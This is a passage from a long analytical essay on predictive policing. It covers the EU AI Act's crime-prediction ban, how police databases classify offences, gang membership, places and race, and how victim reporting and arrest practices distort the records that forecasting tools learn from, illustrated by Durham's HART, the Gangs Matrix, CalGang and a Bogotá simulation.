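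She wants deeper audits, backed by law, that also examine a tool's assumptions and its effects on people. But she argues that until the justice system deals with racially biased decisions such as arrests, the data they generate should not be used to predict risk. That would effectively suspend a tool like Chicago's list, which was built on arrests.

Other critics fear that once a tool passes an audit, officials will cite the result whenever anyone objects to how police use it. The political question of how much policing a neighbourhood should have would then become a dispute over error rates that few residents could join. Movva makes this argument about the scores American judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In Movva's view, such tools make discriminatory treatment look objectively supported and depoliticise it. Movva would rather use data science to study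 how institutions criminalise communities.

Drawing on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, Watson-Daniels (2024) describes in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* a habit of treating racism as something only openly racist people do. This habit helps explain why a formula that leaves out race can seem innocent. Watson-Daniels argues that researchers should continue fairness work but pay more attention to racial history.

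There is little evidence that audits legitimise bad systems. Neither Ugwudike nor Movva measures whether police expand their use of a tool after a favourable audit. Audits can also help opponents of these systems, and Movva's own case draws on a comparison by the news organisation ProPublica of error rates by race in COMPAS, a score used in American courts. The danger is probably greatest when a department or vendor audits itself and nobody has the power to act on a bad result.

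Amnesty International UK wants predictive policing banned. The main finding of its February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, was that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive systems. Amnesty argued in the report that using them breaches Britain's domestic and international human rights obligations. Its chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, said in the organisation's announcement that the systems "have been built with discriminatory data and serve only to supercharge racism". The campaign for a ban drew 19,403 supporters, according to Amnesty International UK's *19,403 people called on the UK to ban "crime predicting" technology*.

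The announcement also says that these forces are racially profiling communities. The count of forces alone supports only a much weaker claim. The profiling claim needs something like the four premises above, which fit better with a system that uses stops and drug arrests than with one that uses householders' burglary reports.

A ban on the software would not end hot-spot policing, either. Police would still have their crime records, and a sergeant with a pin map would probably send cars to many of the same streets. Prohibitionists can answer that residents would find a sergeant's map easier to challenge because it lacks the scientific authority of an algorithm. A ban might therefore bring some benefit, but it would not by itself reduce the number of patrols.

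### The European ban

The European Union has banned one form of crime prediction. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act have been in place since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of those prohibitions, sets out three conditions for the ban on crime prediction, all of which must hold:

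- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
- It does so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of software that picks out suspicious behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person meaningfully reviews the result. The guidelines are not binding, but they require any extra factor to be real, substantial and meaningful, so a developer can't escape the ban by adding a token one.

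It is debatable whether the EU ban would cover a list like Chicago's. A computer calculated each score from the person's own record, which seems close to what the ban forbids. But a department could say that arrests are verifiable facts and that its commanders weighed the score alongside nine other criteria. It could add that the list also predicted who would be shot, and that the ban covers only predictions of offending. A critic would reply that verifying an arrest doesn't establish that the person committed the offence.

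The ban does not cover most place-based systems. The Commission's guidelines exclude area-based crime forecasts that do not profile individuals, but the law firm Freshfields notes that this exclusion ends if police use location data to profile a person. The ban would therefore not cover PredPol's map, but it might cover a system that rated a man as dangerous solely because of his address. The ban also excludes predictions of administrative offences, most risk assessments of companies, and systems used only for national security.

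Britain is outside the EU, so the ban does not apply to the forces Amnesty counted. Even if Parliament copied it, the law would not cover place-based systems, which far more British forces had used than person-based ones.

The gap follows from the reason for the ban. The Act's recitals state that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, a principle connected to the presumption of innocence. A map of burglary risk rates places rather than people, so it does not conflict with that principle. But structural critics object to the history behind the records, and their objection applies to maps as much as to scores for individuals. The guidelines warn that using historical crime data to predict other people's behaviour may reinforce bias, but the prohibition covers only predictions about individuals.

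Other parts of the AI Act may not fill the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that systems outside the ban are classed as high-risk and carry duties such as human oversight. But the entry it cites concerns assessments of individuals, so it may not cover crime maps. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exempts police scoring from that ban if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the resulting treatment is lawful and proportionate.

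Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package but left the crime-prediction ban in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, describes the changes as simplifying the law while keeping its main provisions. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, reports that the package added two prohibitions to the existing eight, covering non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns policing. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from November, notes that the package also delays some compliance requirements. If the high-risk rules were delayed, person-based systems that fall outside the ban would go longer without those safeguards.

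## How police databases define crime, gangs, places and race

The European ban lets police use AI to support an assessment based on objective, verifiable facts. Whether a database entry is such a fact depends on who made it and what rule they followed. A burglary record usually begins with a householder's report of a break-in, while a gang record may begin with an officer's opinion of someone's friends. A model can treat both records the same way.

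### Offences

An offence enters the records when an officer or call handler assigns somebody's account to a legal category, under rules that discard detail. Until 2021, for example, the FBI's main crime statistics generally counted only the most serious offence in an incident, so a robbery that ended in a killing appeared only as a homicide. Developers then choose which categories a forecasting system will predict, and that choice can affect the system's map more than any error in the records.

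Lavigne, Clifton and Tseng (2017) made this point in *Predicting Financial Crime* with a working parody, White Collar Crime Risk Zones, which forecast financial crime across the United States down to the city block. According to The New Inquiry, the magazine that launched it, they trained the system on incidents dating back to 1964 from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-governmental regulator of financial firms. Their methods included risk terrain modelling, which Snider recommends for street crime. Lavigne told BuzzFeed News that the project was "both a troll and totally sincere", and asked what would happen if police went to financial districts and frisked white men in business suits.

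The choice and weighting of offences can change which district a crime map ranks first, even when every record is accurate. Suppose police record 40 burglaries and 300 frauds in a business district in a year, and 100 burglaries and 20 frauds in a residential district. A map of burglaries alone ranks the residential district first, by 100 to 40. A map that counts both offences equally ranks the business district first, by 340 to 120. If the designers decide that one burglary does as much harm as five frauds, the residential district leads again, by 520 to 500.

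The parody has weaknesses as a forecast. Lavigne conceded that financial crime is not tied to a location, and a fraud recorded at a Manhattan office may have victims in every state. Above the Law, a legal news site, called the project a joke and objected that FINRA's jurisdiction covers only some white-collar conduct, which skews the results. The New Inquiry reported the system's accuracy as 90.12 per cent, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many blocks had any recorded offence.

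Police also have a practical reason to leave fraud off a patrol map, since a marked car may deter a burglar but won't prevent accounting fraud. This reason supports using a burglary map to plan burglary patrols, but it gives little support for calling the mapped squares the city's dangerous places, because the designers never compared them with places where other crimes occur. That description can have legal consequences in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that officers may count a high-crime area among their reasons for stopping someone.

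Person-based systems involve the same kind of choice. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide what to do with people under arrest. HART rated a person high risk if it predicted a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if it predicted only lesser offences, and low risk if it predicted none. Serious offences included murder, wounding, robbery, sexual offences and firearms offences. A common assault on a partner did not count as serious, even if it was one of a series.

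The tool's testers treated an arrest as an offence. They counted one high-risk forecast as correct because police arrested the man for robbery within two months, although they took no further action. They counted a low-risk forecast as a dangerous error because police charged the man with arson and wounding, although a court found him not guilty. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, accept this limitation but think good tools can reduce it, particularly when predicting violent crime.

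### Gang membership

Police decide who counts as a gang member, usually from several pieces of evidence that would each be lawful and unremarkable alone. Victims do not report gang membership, and in most cases no court rules on it.

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. Entry required reliable intelligence from more than one source that a person belonged to a gang, and the sources could include partner agencies such as local councils. An automated score then ranked each person red, amber or green according to the harm they seemed likely to cause. In October 2017 the Matrix listed about 3,800 people, of whom 78 per cent were Black, compared with about 13 per cent of London's population.

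The official reviews are better evidence of misclassification than these percentages, which, like those for Chicago's gang label, do not prove it on their own. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from it. That December, a review by the Mayor of London's policing office concluded that young Black men were over-represented even relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims.

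The mayor's review also found that people offended less after police added them to the Matrix. This is only weak evidence in the Matrix's favour, because police tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, and many would have offended less afterwards anyway. In 2022 the force settled a legal challenge and accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It closed the database in 2024.

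California's shared database, CalGang, had a more detailed rule. To add someone, officers generally needed two items from a list that included admitting membership, having gang tattoos, wearing gang clothing, visiting gang areas and associating with known members. When the California State Auditor examined the database in 2016, about two-thirds of the people in it were Latino and a fifth were Black. The auditor checked the entries of 100 people at four agencies and found that 13 should not have been in the database. The agencies lacked adequate evidence for 131 of the 563 criteria that officers had ticked. The database also included 42 people who were supposedly less than a year old when police added them, 28 of them for admitting that they were gang members.

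The entries for infants were presumably typing errors, which a check on dates of birth would have caught. The criteria are harder to fix. Someone who grows up on an estate with a gang can meet two of them without doing anything wrong, by going home to a gang area and talking to a cousin who is a member. The association criterion also lets the label spread. Once officers enter the cousin as a member, each of the cousin's friends is associated with a known member and needs to meet only one more criterion to qualify.

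A gang label can then add a fixed number of points to a person's score. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studied the Los Angeles police, described a system there that added five points for gang membership, five for a violent criminal history and one for each recent police contact. An officer who classified someone as a gang member, or stopped him five times, could therefore raise his score as much as a violent criminal history would.

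### Associations as stored facts

Detectives have long drawn charts of who knows whom. Linked-record platforms map such connections automatically, at a much larger scale, and make them available to every later user. The best-known supplier is Palantir, an American data company whose software the Los Angeles police adopted. Its customers define types of object, such as a person, car, address, telephone or event, and the types of link that can join them. The software then matches records from separate files to the same object.

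Suppose an officer stops a car and writes down the names of the driver and passenger. The platform finds or creates an object for each man and links both to the stop and the car. A detective who later searches for the driver will also see the passenger through these links. The officer recorded only that the two men shared a car on a particular evening, but the detective's screen can show the passenger as an "associate", which could mean a friend, a colleague or a stranger sharing a ride.

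These networks grow quickly. If each person has 20 links and none overlap, a search from one suspect reaches 20 people at the first step and another 380 at the second. Brayne found that the Los Angeles network could include people who had never had direct contact with police, who might be there because they shared an address or a telephone record with someone who had.

A recorded link between people is useful as a lead when an investigator has a crime to solve. A missing person's telephone contacts may also be the quickest way to find that person. But counting links is a problematic way for a model to measure risk, because the count depends partly on how often police have stopped a person's friends. Recording the source, date and reason for each link at least allows someone to notice this.

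### Places, postcodes and poverty

A model can also use where someone lives as data about that person. HART's developers built it from about 104,000 occasions on which police took someone into custody between 2008 and 2012. Most of its 34 predictors concerned criminal history (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). Race was not a predictor, but the first part of the suspect's postcode was, and so was a code from Mosaic, a product that the credit-checking company Experian sold mainly for marketing.

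Experian's Mosaic sorts British postcodes and households into 66 types. *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), an investigation by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported that the types included "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Experian drew on family names linked to ethnicity, benefit and tax credit data, exam results, energy use and the ratio of gardens to buildings. Its description of "Asian Heritage" included extended families in cheap Victorian terraces, where those who worked mostly had low-paid jobs in transport or food service. A police force that bought the Mosaic code therefore got a single variable that combined ethnicity and poverty.

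HART was a random forest, a large set of decision trees built from different samples of the data. Each of its 509 trees applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the suspect's data and produced a vote for high, moderate or low risk. The result with the most votes became the forecast. A tree could test the postcode after age and before previous arrests, so the same postcode might raise one person's risk and make no difference to another's. "Asian Heritage" therefore did not add a fixed number of points to a suspect's risk.

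The result affected whether a suspect might avoid prosecution. People rated moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared them a criminal conviction if they completed it, but those rated high risk could not. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by Fair Trials, a group that wants such tools banned, counts 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 3,292 came out as high risk.

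Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice, replied to Big Brother Watch that the Mosaic code was only one variable in an initial model and that the custody sergeant made the final decision. Law Gazette reported that Experian denied its categories were crude and said it used more than 450 data variables. That answers a complaint about accuracy better than one about relevance, because even a precise code describes a suspect's neighbours.

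Big Brother Watch did not show how often "Asian Heritage" applied to suspects in Durham or how much it changed their forecasts. County Durham is more than 95 per cent white, so the postcode variables there probably tracked poverty much more than race. In Birmingham or east London, the same variables would probably track race more closely.

The tool's developers saw part of the problem before the campaigners did. A 2017 draft of the Oswald paper, two of whose authors had worked on HART, accepted that the postcode could be indirectly related to deprivation. It also warned that the postcode could create a feedback loop, a passage quoted in Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The draft said that the team aimed to remove one of the two postcode predictors. A news report from the time, *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, identified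 it as the first part of the postcode, which would have left Mosaic in place. Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a freedom of information request that Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the 2018 investigation.

HART also used only Durham's own police records, so it missed people's histories elsewhere. In one case, 454 of its 509 decision trees classified a man as low risk, although two other forces had linked him to domestic abuse or drugs. Police arrested him for a serious offence about three months later. Someone with the same conduct whose arrests were all in Durham's records would have looked more dangerous.

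When the developers tested HART on nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013, its forecasts were correct 62.8 per cent of the time. Fair Trials cites a later figure of 53.8 per cent and compares it to flipping a coin. HART had three possible forecasts, so a better comparison is forecasting "moderate" for everybody, which would have been correct about 49 per cent of the time in the data used to build HART. On that rough comparison HART did better, though not by much. Police Professional dates the end of HART's use to September 2020, while Kent and colleagues give 2021. The force said it could not spare the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements.

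The Dutch police put population data directly into a place-based system. Their Crime Anticipation System, which began in Amsterdam and went national in 2017, divides the country into squares 125 metres on a side. It has used past crimes, the distance to known suspects' homes and official statistics on the people living in each area. Early inputs included the numbers of one-parent households, benefit recipients and "non-Western" residents.

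The last category depended on policy choices that are not clear from its name. The Dutch statistics office counted someone as non-Western if at least one parent came from Africa, Latin America, Turkey or most of Asia, even if the person had been born in Amsterdam. It classed Japan and Indonesia as Western. The police later dropped this variable, but that would have changed the forecasts little if the benefit and household counts were high in the same squares.

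Benefit and social housing records cover only people who need the state's help. A family that pays for its own home, counselling and drug treatment leaves little in such files. If an analyst adds public-service records to improve a forecast, the extra detail will mostly describe poor households. The model will have more ways to distinguish among those households by risk, but almost no new information about anyone else. Defenders of including deprivation data can say that it helps predict some crimes and that a model without it may miss places that need protection.

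More records of poor people can also help protect them. In 2024, California began requiring officers to record whether a person they stopped appeared to be homeless. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) found stark differences in how officers treated people they saw as housed and those they saw as unhoused. Nobody could have measured those differences before the state created the category.

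### Race

A race field may record how people describe themselves or how an officer classified them by sight. British police forces often hold both, with a long list of ethnic groups for the person's own answer and a short set of codes for the officer's. Practice varies across the United States, where some police records use the person's own description and others use state records or an official's observation.

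California requires officers to record the race they perceive a driver to be and forbids them to ask. The board reasons that profiling depends partly on what an officer perceives, so recording a driver's own description could hide the profiling the state wants to detect. In 2024, 533 agencies reported just over 5 million stops under this rule.

Recording the race that officers perceive suits the data's purpose but complicates some comparisons with population surveys, which ask residents to report their own race. The board found that officers stopped people they perceived as multiracial less often than the state's population would suggest. But an officer may well record a driver with one Black and one white parent as a single race, which lowers the multiracial count and raises another group's. Part of the apparent shortfall therefore probably comes from comparing two different measurements.

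Official lists of racial categories also change. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) traces the American list to a 1977 federal directive, which listed five groups, including "Hispanic". A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity separate from race, split Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. In 2024 the government combined the race and ethnicity questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. An auditor who compares arrests across these dates could find a change in a group's numbers caused only by the new categories.

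Police data is especially likely to undercount Latino people. If a form asks for race and has no Hispanic option, officers often record them as "white". In 2015 the Austin television station KXAN found that Texas state troopers had recorded large numbers of drivers with Hispanic names as white. Texas then told troopers to ask drivers their race, which California forbids.

Recording Latino people as white can greatly change the results of an audit. Suppose a person-based system flags 60 of 600 white people, 50 of 200 Latino people and 60 of 200 Black people. The rates are 10, 25 and 30 per cent, so Black people are three times as likely as white people to be flagged. If the police file lists every Latino person as white, the white rate becomes 110 of 800, or about 14 per cent. Although the system flags the same people, the ratio between the Black and white rates falls from 3 to about 2.2,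 and the audit no longer shows the high rate for Latino people.

Hanna and colleagues argue that race has several dimensions that need not agree, so the problem goes beyond careless data entry. They distinguish the identity a person would give in their own words, the box the person ticks on a form, the race others see, the race the person thinks others see, and physical features such as skin colour. Each suits different research. A study of voting might use identity, while a study of racial profiling would do better with the race a stranger perceives at first sight.

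Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race against several kinds of inequality, and each measure gave a different picture of inequality. There is also evidence that people's description of their own race can change after imprisonment or unemployment. If an arrest can change the race in a person's later records, the race data that audits use to measure disparity are partly a product of policing, although audits normally treat race as fixed before the police become involved.

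ProPublica's comparison of COMPAS scores, the field's most famous audit, used race data from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, who co-wrote the analysis, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Nobody can therefore say how much of the measured gap between Black and white defendants depends on the sheriff's categories. This doesn't overturn ProPublica's result, since a large gap could remain even with a good deal of misclassification.

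There may be no single right measure of race for predictive policing. Software can compute a score without anyone seeing the person, but many of the arrests in the data began with an officer looking at someone. Perceived race is therefore better for asking whether officers' decisions shaped the data, while self-described race is better for asking which communities bear the consequences. Where a department records both, an auditor can calculate each metric twice and publish both results. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible, and any disagreement between them would be useful to know about.

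### What makes a category defensible

Every database needs categories. Without them, a police department could not count burglaries, notice a run of stabbings or find out whether its officers stop Black drivers too often. Critics also depend on police categories, since the figures for the Gangs Matrix came from its own race field.

Kent and colleagues compare assessment tools with unaided officers, citing a review of 31 studies which found that the tools were generally more accurate than unstructured judgment. They conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. That is a reasonable general rule, but it doesn't justify including any particular variable. A department could keep HART's criminal history data, remove the marketing data, and check how much accuracy it lost.

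Oswald and colleagues offer a checklist called ALGO-CARE for such decisions. Its criteria include whether the data have a rational connection to a policing aim, whether their origin and quality are sound, whether the categories avoid "broad-brush" grouping, and how anyone could challenge the result. Mosaic did badly on grouping because it classified a suspect partly by his neighbours, and the Gangs Matrix was hard to challenge because people generally did not know they were on it.

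Police may have a good reason for that secrecy. Kent and colleagues note that people who know what triggers a high-risk rating could hide it, and a real gang member might do so. But a force can keep an entry from its subject and still let an independent reviewer check the evidence and whether it is out of date. California's auditor reviewed CalGang entries in this way.

A category can be subjective and still defensible. California records perceived race as an officer's impression and uses it to study how officers behave. The label "gang member" may rest on weaker evidence, such as a person's clothing and companions, yet people who read it take it as a fact about that person's criminal life. The label would be easier to defend if the entry said "seen twice with two named people, March 2016" and expired after a set period. It would also be less useful to a model that takes a yes-or-no input,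 and a department would have to decide whether that loss matters.

Rules that define offences cannot settle which ones belong on a predictive map. Burglary and fraud are both well defined, but a department that recorded each of them perfectly would still have to decide whose losses its patrols and detectives should try to prevent.

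## How far recorded crime differs from crime committed

No police department records every burglary or every fraud. For one type of offence in one area, the number in police records is:

R = C × r

A forecasting model learns from the number of recorded offences, which depends on how many offences are committed and what share of them is recorded. Nobody knows how many are committed, so the recorded count is a measurement of that number, and its accuracy may vary from one street to the next.

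A map ranks areas against each other, which makes the comparison between two areas more important than either total:

R₁ ÷ R₂ = (C₁ ÷ C₂) × (r₁ ÷ r₂)

Uneven recording distorts a crime map more than low recording does. If police record 40 per cent of burglaries in every area, the map ranks areas correctly even though most burglaries are missing. If they record 60 per cent in one area and 30 per cent in another, and both areas have the same number of burglaries, the first appears to have twice as many as the second.

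Three things determine the recording rate. Let v be the share of offences that victims or witnesses report, k the share of those reports that police enter as that offence, and d the share of unreported offences that officers discover for themselves. Then:

r = v × k + (1 − v) × d

Suppose residents report half of all burglaries, police record nine-tenths of those reports, and patrols discover 2 per cent of the rest. Police then record 46 per cent of burglaries, and doubling the patrols' discoveries raises that only to 47 per cent. But hardly anyone reports drug possession, so nearly all recorded possession offences come from police discoveries, and doubling the discoveries roughly doubles the recorded crime. This is why PredPol advises leaving drug offences out.

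### What victims report

The best American evidence on reporting comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people directly about nonfatal crimes, whether or not anyone told the police. The FBI's data cover only incidents that police agencies know about (Remrey and Tinney, 2026, *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*). In the 2024 survey, police learned of 48 per cent of violent crimes and 30 per cent of property crimes, including 75 per cent of car thefts, 41 per cent of burglaries and 25 per cent of other household thefts (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). A map that adds recorded car thefts to recorded burglaries therefore gives a stolen car nearly twice the weight of a burgled home.

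Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisals, think the crime too trivial, or believe the police would do nothing. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents' willingness to report depended more on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate than on whether they thought them effective. In Milwaukee, residents reported far less crime, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after the media publicised police violence against an unarmed Black man. Other research found that people were less likely to report crimes after police had stopped or approached them, and that this effect was larger for African Americans and poorer people.

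These findings suggest that heavy policing can distort a neighbourhood's records in both directions. It probably raises d, because more officers are there to find offences, and lowers v, because fewer residents call the police. The same district could then have too many recorded drug offences and too few recorded burglaries.

Other American surveys further complicate the critique. Min Xie and Janet Lauritsen found that victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. An earlier study also found high reporting of such crimes. Neighbourhood poverty had no consistent effect on reporting. In one study, it was associated with lower reporting of simple assaults but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

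If two neighbourhoods had equal numbers of assaults, and victims reported 44 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other, the first would have about 47 per cent more assaults on record. The records would exaggerate the difference between the neighbourhoods, as critics say police data do. But the exaggeration would come from residents asking for help, and a defender of predictive policing could fairly say that a patrol sent to the first neighbourhood was answering them.

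### What patrols find and what police write down

Offences differ greatly in how much their records depend on patrols. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), a study of how language models judge urban areas, sorts Chicago incidents into four tiers by "enforcement elasticity", meaning how far the recorded rate depends on where officers go. In its Los Angeles data, about 22,000 incidents, or 2.3 per cent of those it classified, fell in the discretionary tier. A vendor that drops discretionary offences may lose little data, but nearly all the data it keeps still depends on what victims report and what police do with the reports.

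Police have little discretion over recording homicides, so r, the share of crimes recorded, should be close to 1 for homicide in every neighbourhood. Homicide counts are therefore a useful check on claims that differences between districts exist only in the records. They can't replace burglary data, because homicides are too rare to be used for ranking small grid squares from day to day.

Police can also lose or change a report after they receive it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) cites an example from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities there were less willing to complain at all. Rejected complaints and unreported crimes both lower the recorded count, and the count alone doesn't show which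 occurred.

Pressure to improve the figures can have the same effect. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, describe New York precinct commanders who went to crime scenes and persuaded victims not to file complaints, which kept the count of serious crimes down. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol. There is no evidence that the software used those records, and in its early trials in the city it forecast burglary and vehicle crime, which the error would not have affected.

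Some officers in New York also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. These records correspond to no real offence, so the equation would need another term, F, for false entries: R = C × r + F. Dividing R by r would then overestimate C, even if the recording rate were known exactly.

### Records from periods of unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues examined how often forecasting systems could have learned from such records. They identified thirteen American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under government investigation or court-monitored reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They compared the findings about police conduct with public information about each system. In nine jurisdictions, police data from the period of misconduct was "available to train or otherwise inform" a system. The evidence for the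 other four was inconclusive.

In this finding, "available" means only that the dates overlapped and the department had the records. It doesn't establish that a developer used them, and Richardson and colleagues say that secrecy often made it hard to connect the records to a developer.

Richardson and colleagues had the strongest evidence for Chicago. The Strategic Subject List used arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, and the years it drew on overlapped with those in which the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the US Justice Department documented unlawful stops and unconstitutional force. But street stops were not inputs to the score, so an unlawful stop would affect it mainly by leading to an arrest, and nobody has counted how many of the arrests began that way. Richardson and colleagues also repeat a press analysis in which more than a third of the people on the list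 had never been arrested or been victims of crime. This seems to conflict with the inspector general's later account, in which people were put on the list because they had been arrested.

"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" infers an extremely high likelihood that some tainted data entered New Orleans's system. The Justice Department had found unlawful stops and arrests there, and a failure to respond properly to violence against women, which would have left records missing. The paper also documents extensive misconduct in Maricopa County, Arizona, but has too little information about the forecasting systems there to assess the risk properly.

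The study gives good reason to ask every department where its training data came from. It does not show how much the suspect records changed any forecast, because that would require running a model with and without them.

### The Bogotá simulation

PredPol's main defence was that it relied on crimes reported by victims. Earlier work, such as the Oakland simulation, had used drug records, so defenders could say that it did not apply to PredPol. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested what happens when a model uses only victim reports.

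Data on how crime reporting rates vary within a city are rare. The researchers found them in a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which questions about 10,000 randomly chosen people across the city's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, between 5 and 18 per cent of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and between 13 and 33 per cent of victims had told the police.

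Differences in reporting rates can make the gap in crime between two districts look larger than it is. Kennedy, a working-class district, had about 1.09 million people, of whom 13 per cent had been victims of crime, and 28 per cent of those victims reported it. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, had about 502,000 people, of whom 18 per cent had been victims, and 13 per cent of those victims reported it. Kennedy therefore had roughly 141,000 victims and 40,000 reports, while Usaquén had roughly 90,000 victims and 12,000 reports. Kennedy had 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many reports.

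Akpinar and colleagues then built an artificial city in which they knew every crime:

1. They used a self-exciting model to scatter a large number of candidate crimes over a map of Bogotá, covering six years and divided into squares one kilometre on a side.
2. They deleted candidates at random in each district until the number left matched its population and victim rate. These were the true crimes.
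3. They deleted crimes again, keeping each one with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. These were the reported crimes.

To save computing time, they cut every district's population to a fortieth of its real size.

The researchers fitted two kinds of forecasting model: a self-exciting model similar to PredPol's, and a moving average, which averages past crime in each square and gives recent days more weight. They trained each kind once on all the artificial crimes and once on only the reported ones, using 1,500 days of data. The models then picked the fifty squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7 per cent of the city, on each of 189 further days. The researchers repeated the whole exercise fifty times with new artificial crimes.

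When the self-exciting model was given data on all crimes, it put about the right number of hot spots in each district. When it was given only reported crimes, it shifted hot spots from districts where fewer victims reported to districts where more did. Usaquén got 20.4 per cent of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy got 126.1 per cent. The lowest true crime rate at which the model marked a square as a hot spot for patrol averaged 0.73 crimes a day in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims reported, which was 2.7 times the average of 0.27 in Kennedy.

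The moving average produced much the same errors, so they came mainly from the data. The simulation included no arrests, patrols or biased officers. Using victims' reports removes the distortion from patrols, but the map still depends on who calls the police.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried to correct for under-reporting by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth but often picked the wrong squares. Usaquén's reporting rate is 0.13, so the correction multiplies every forecast there by nearly eight, including those for squares that looked busy only because more of their crimes survived the second deletion by chance. Shrinking the population probably made this worse, because each square had fewer crimes to average out the chance variation.

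The simulation shows that a large enough difference in reporting between districts will shift patrols, whichever districts report less. It does not show that reporting gaps hurt the poor or any racial group. Usaquén, a wealthy district, lost patrols, as did some poorer districts, while the districts that gained ranged from middle-class to poor. The researchers had no information on the race of the people surveyed. They also held reporting rates fixed and assumed that patrols did not deter crime.

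### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Person-based systems usually learn from arrests, which are a further step away from the offence. Many researchers have treated arrests for violence as the least biased kind, because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

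| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

On these figures, arrest records would understate Black offenders' share of the robberies and assaults that police know about, whereas a critic of predictive policing might have expected them to overstate it.

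Most of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of simple assault offenders were Black, 26 per cent of the incidents led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 per cent were Black, 54 per cent of incidents did. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Police may put less effort into lesser violent crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

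The table therefore provides little evidence about bias within a single city's list, where everyone has dealt with the same department. It also covers only incidents that police knew about, and Hispanic people mostly appear as white in the data. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size and even direction depending on which incidents they examined. They warn against drawing causal conclusions from this estimate.

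Drug offences and drink-driving look different. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated arrest rates from a national survey that asks people about their own drug use and driving, and found that Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to be arrested for such offences. They took arrest rates for theft and violence from the victim survey. For each group and offence, they then calculated:

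crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

If a group has 10 arrests and police arrest someone for 1 offence in 100, its members committed about 1,000 offences. If police arrest someone for 1 offence in 50, its members committed about 500.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas, and distributed the estimated unseen offences among them. They then calculated four risk scores that courts and probation services use. Among people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people, measured against each tool's full range. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points.

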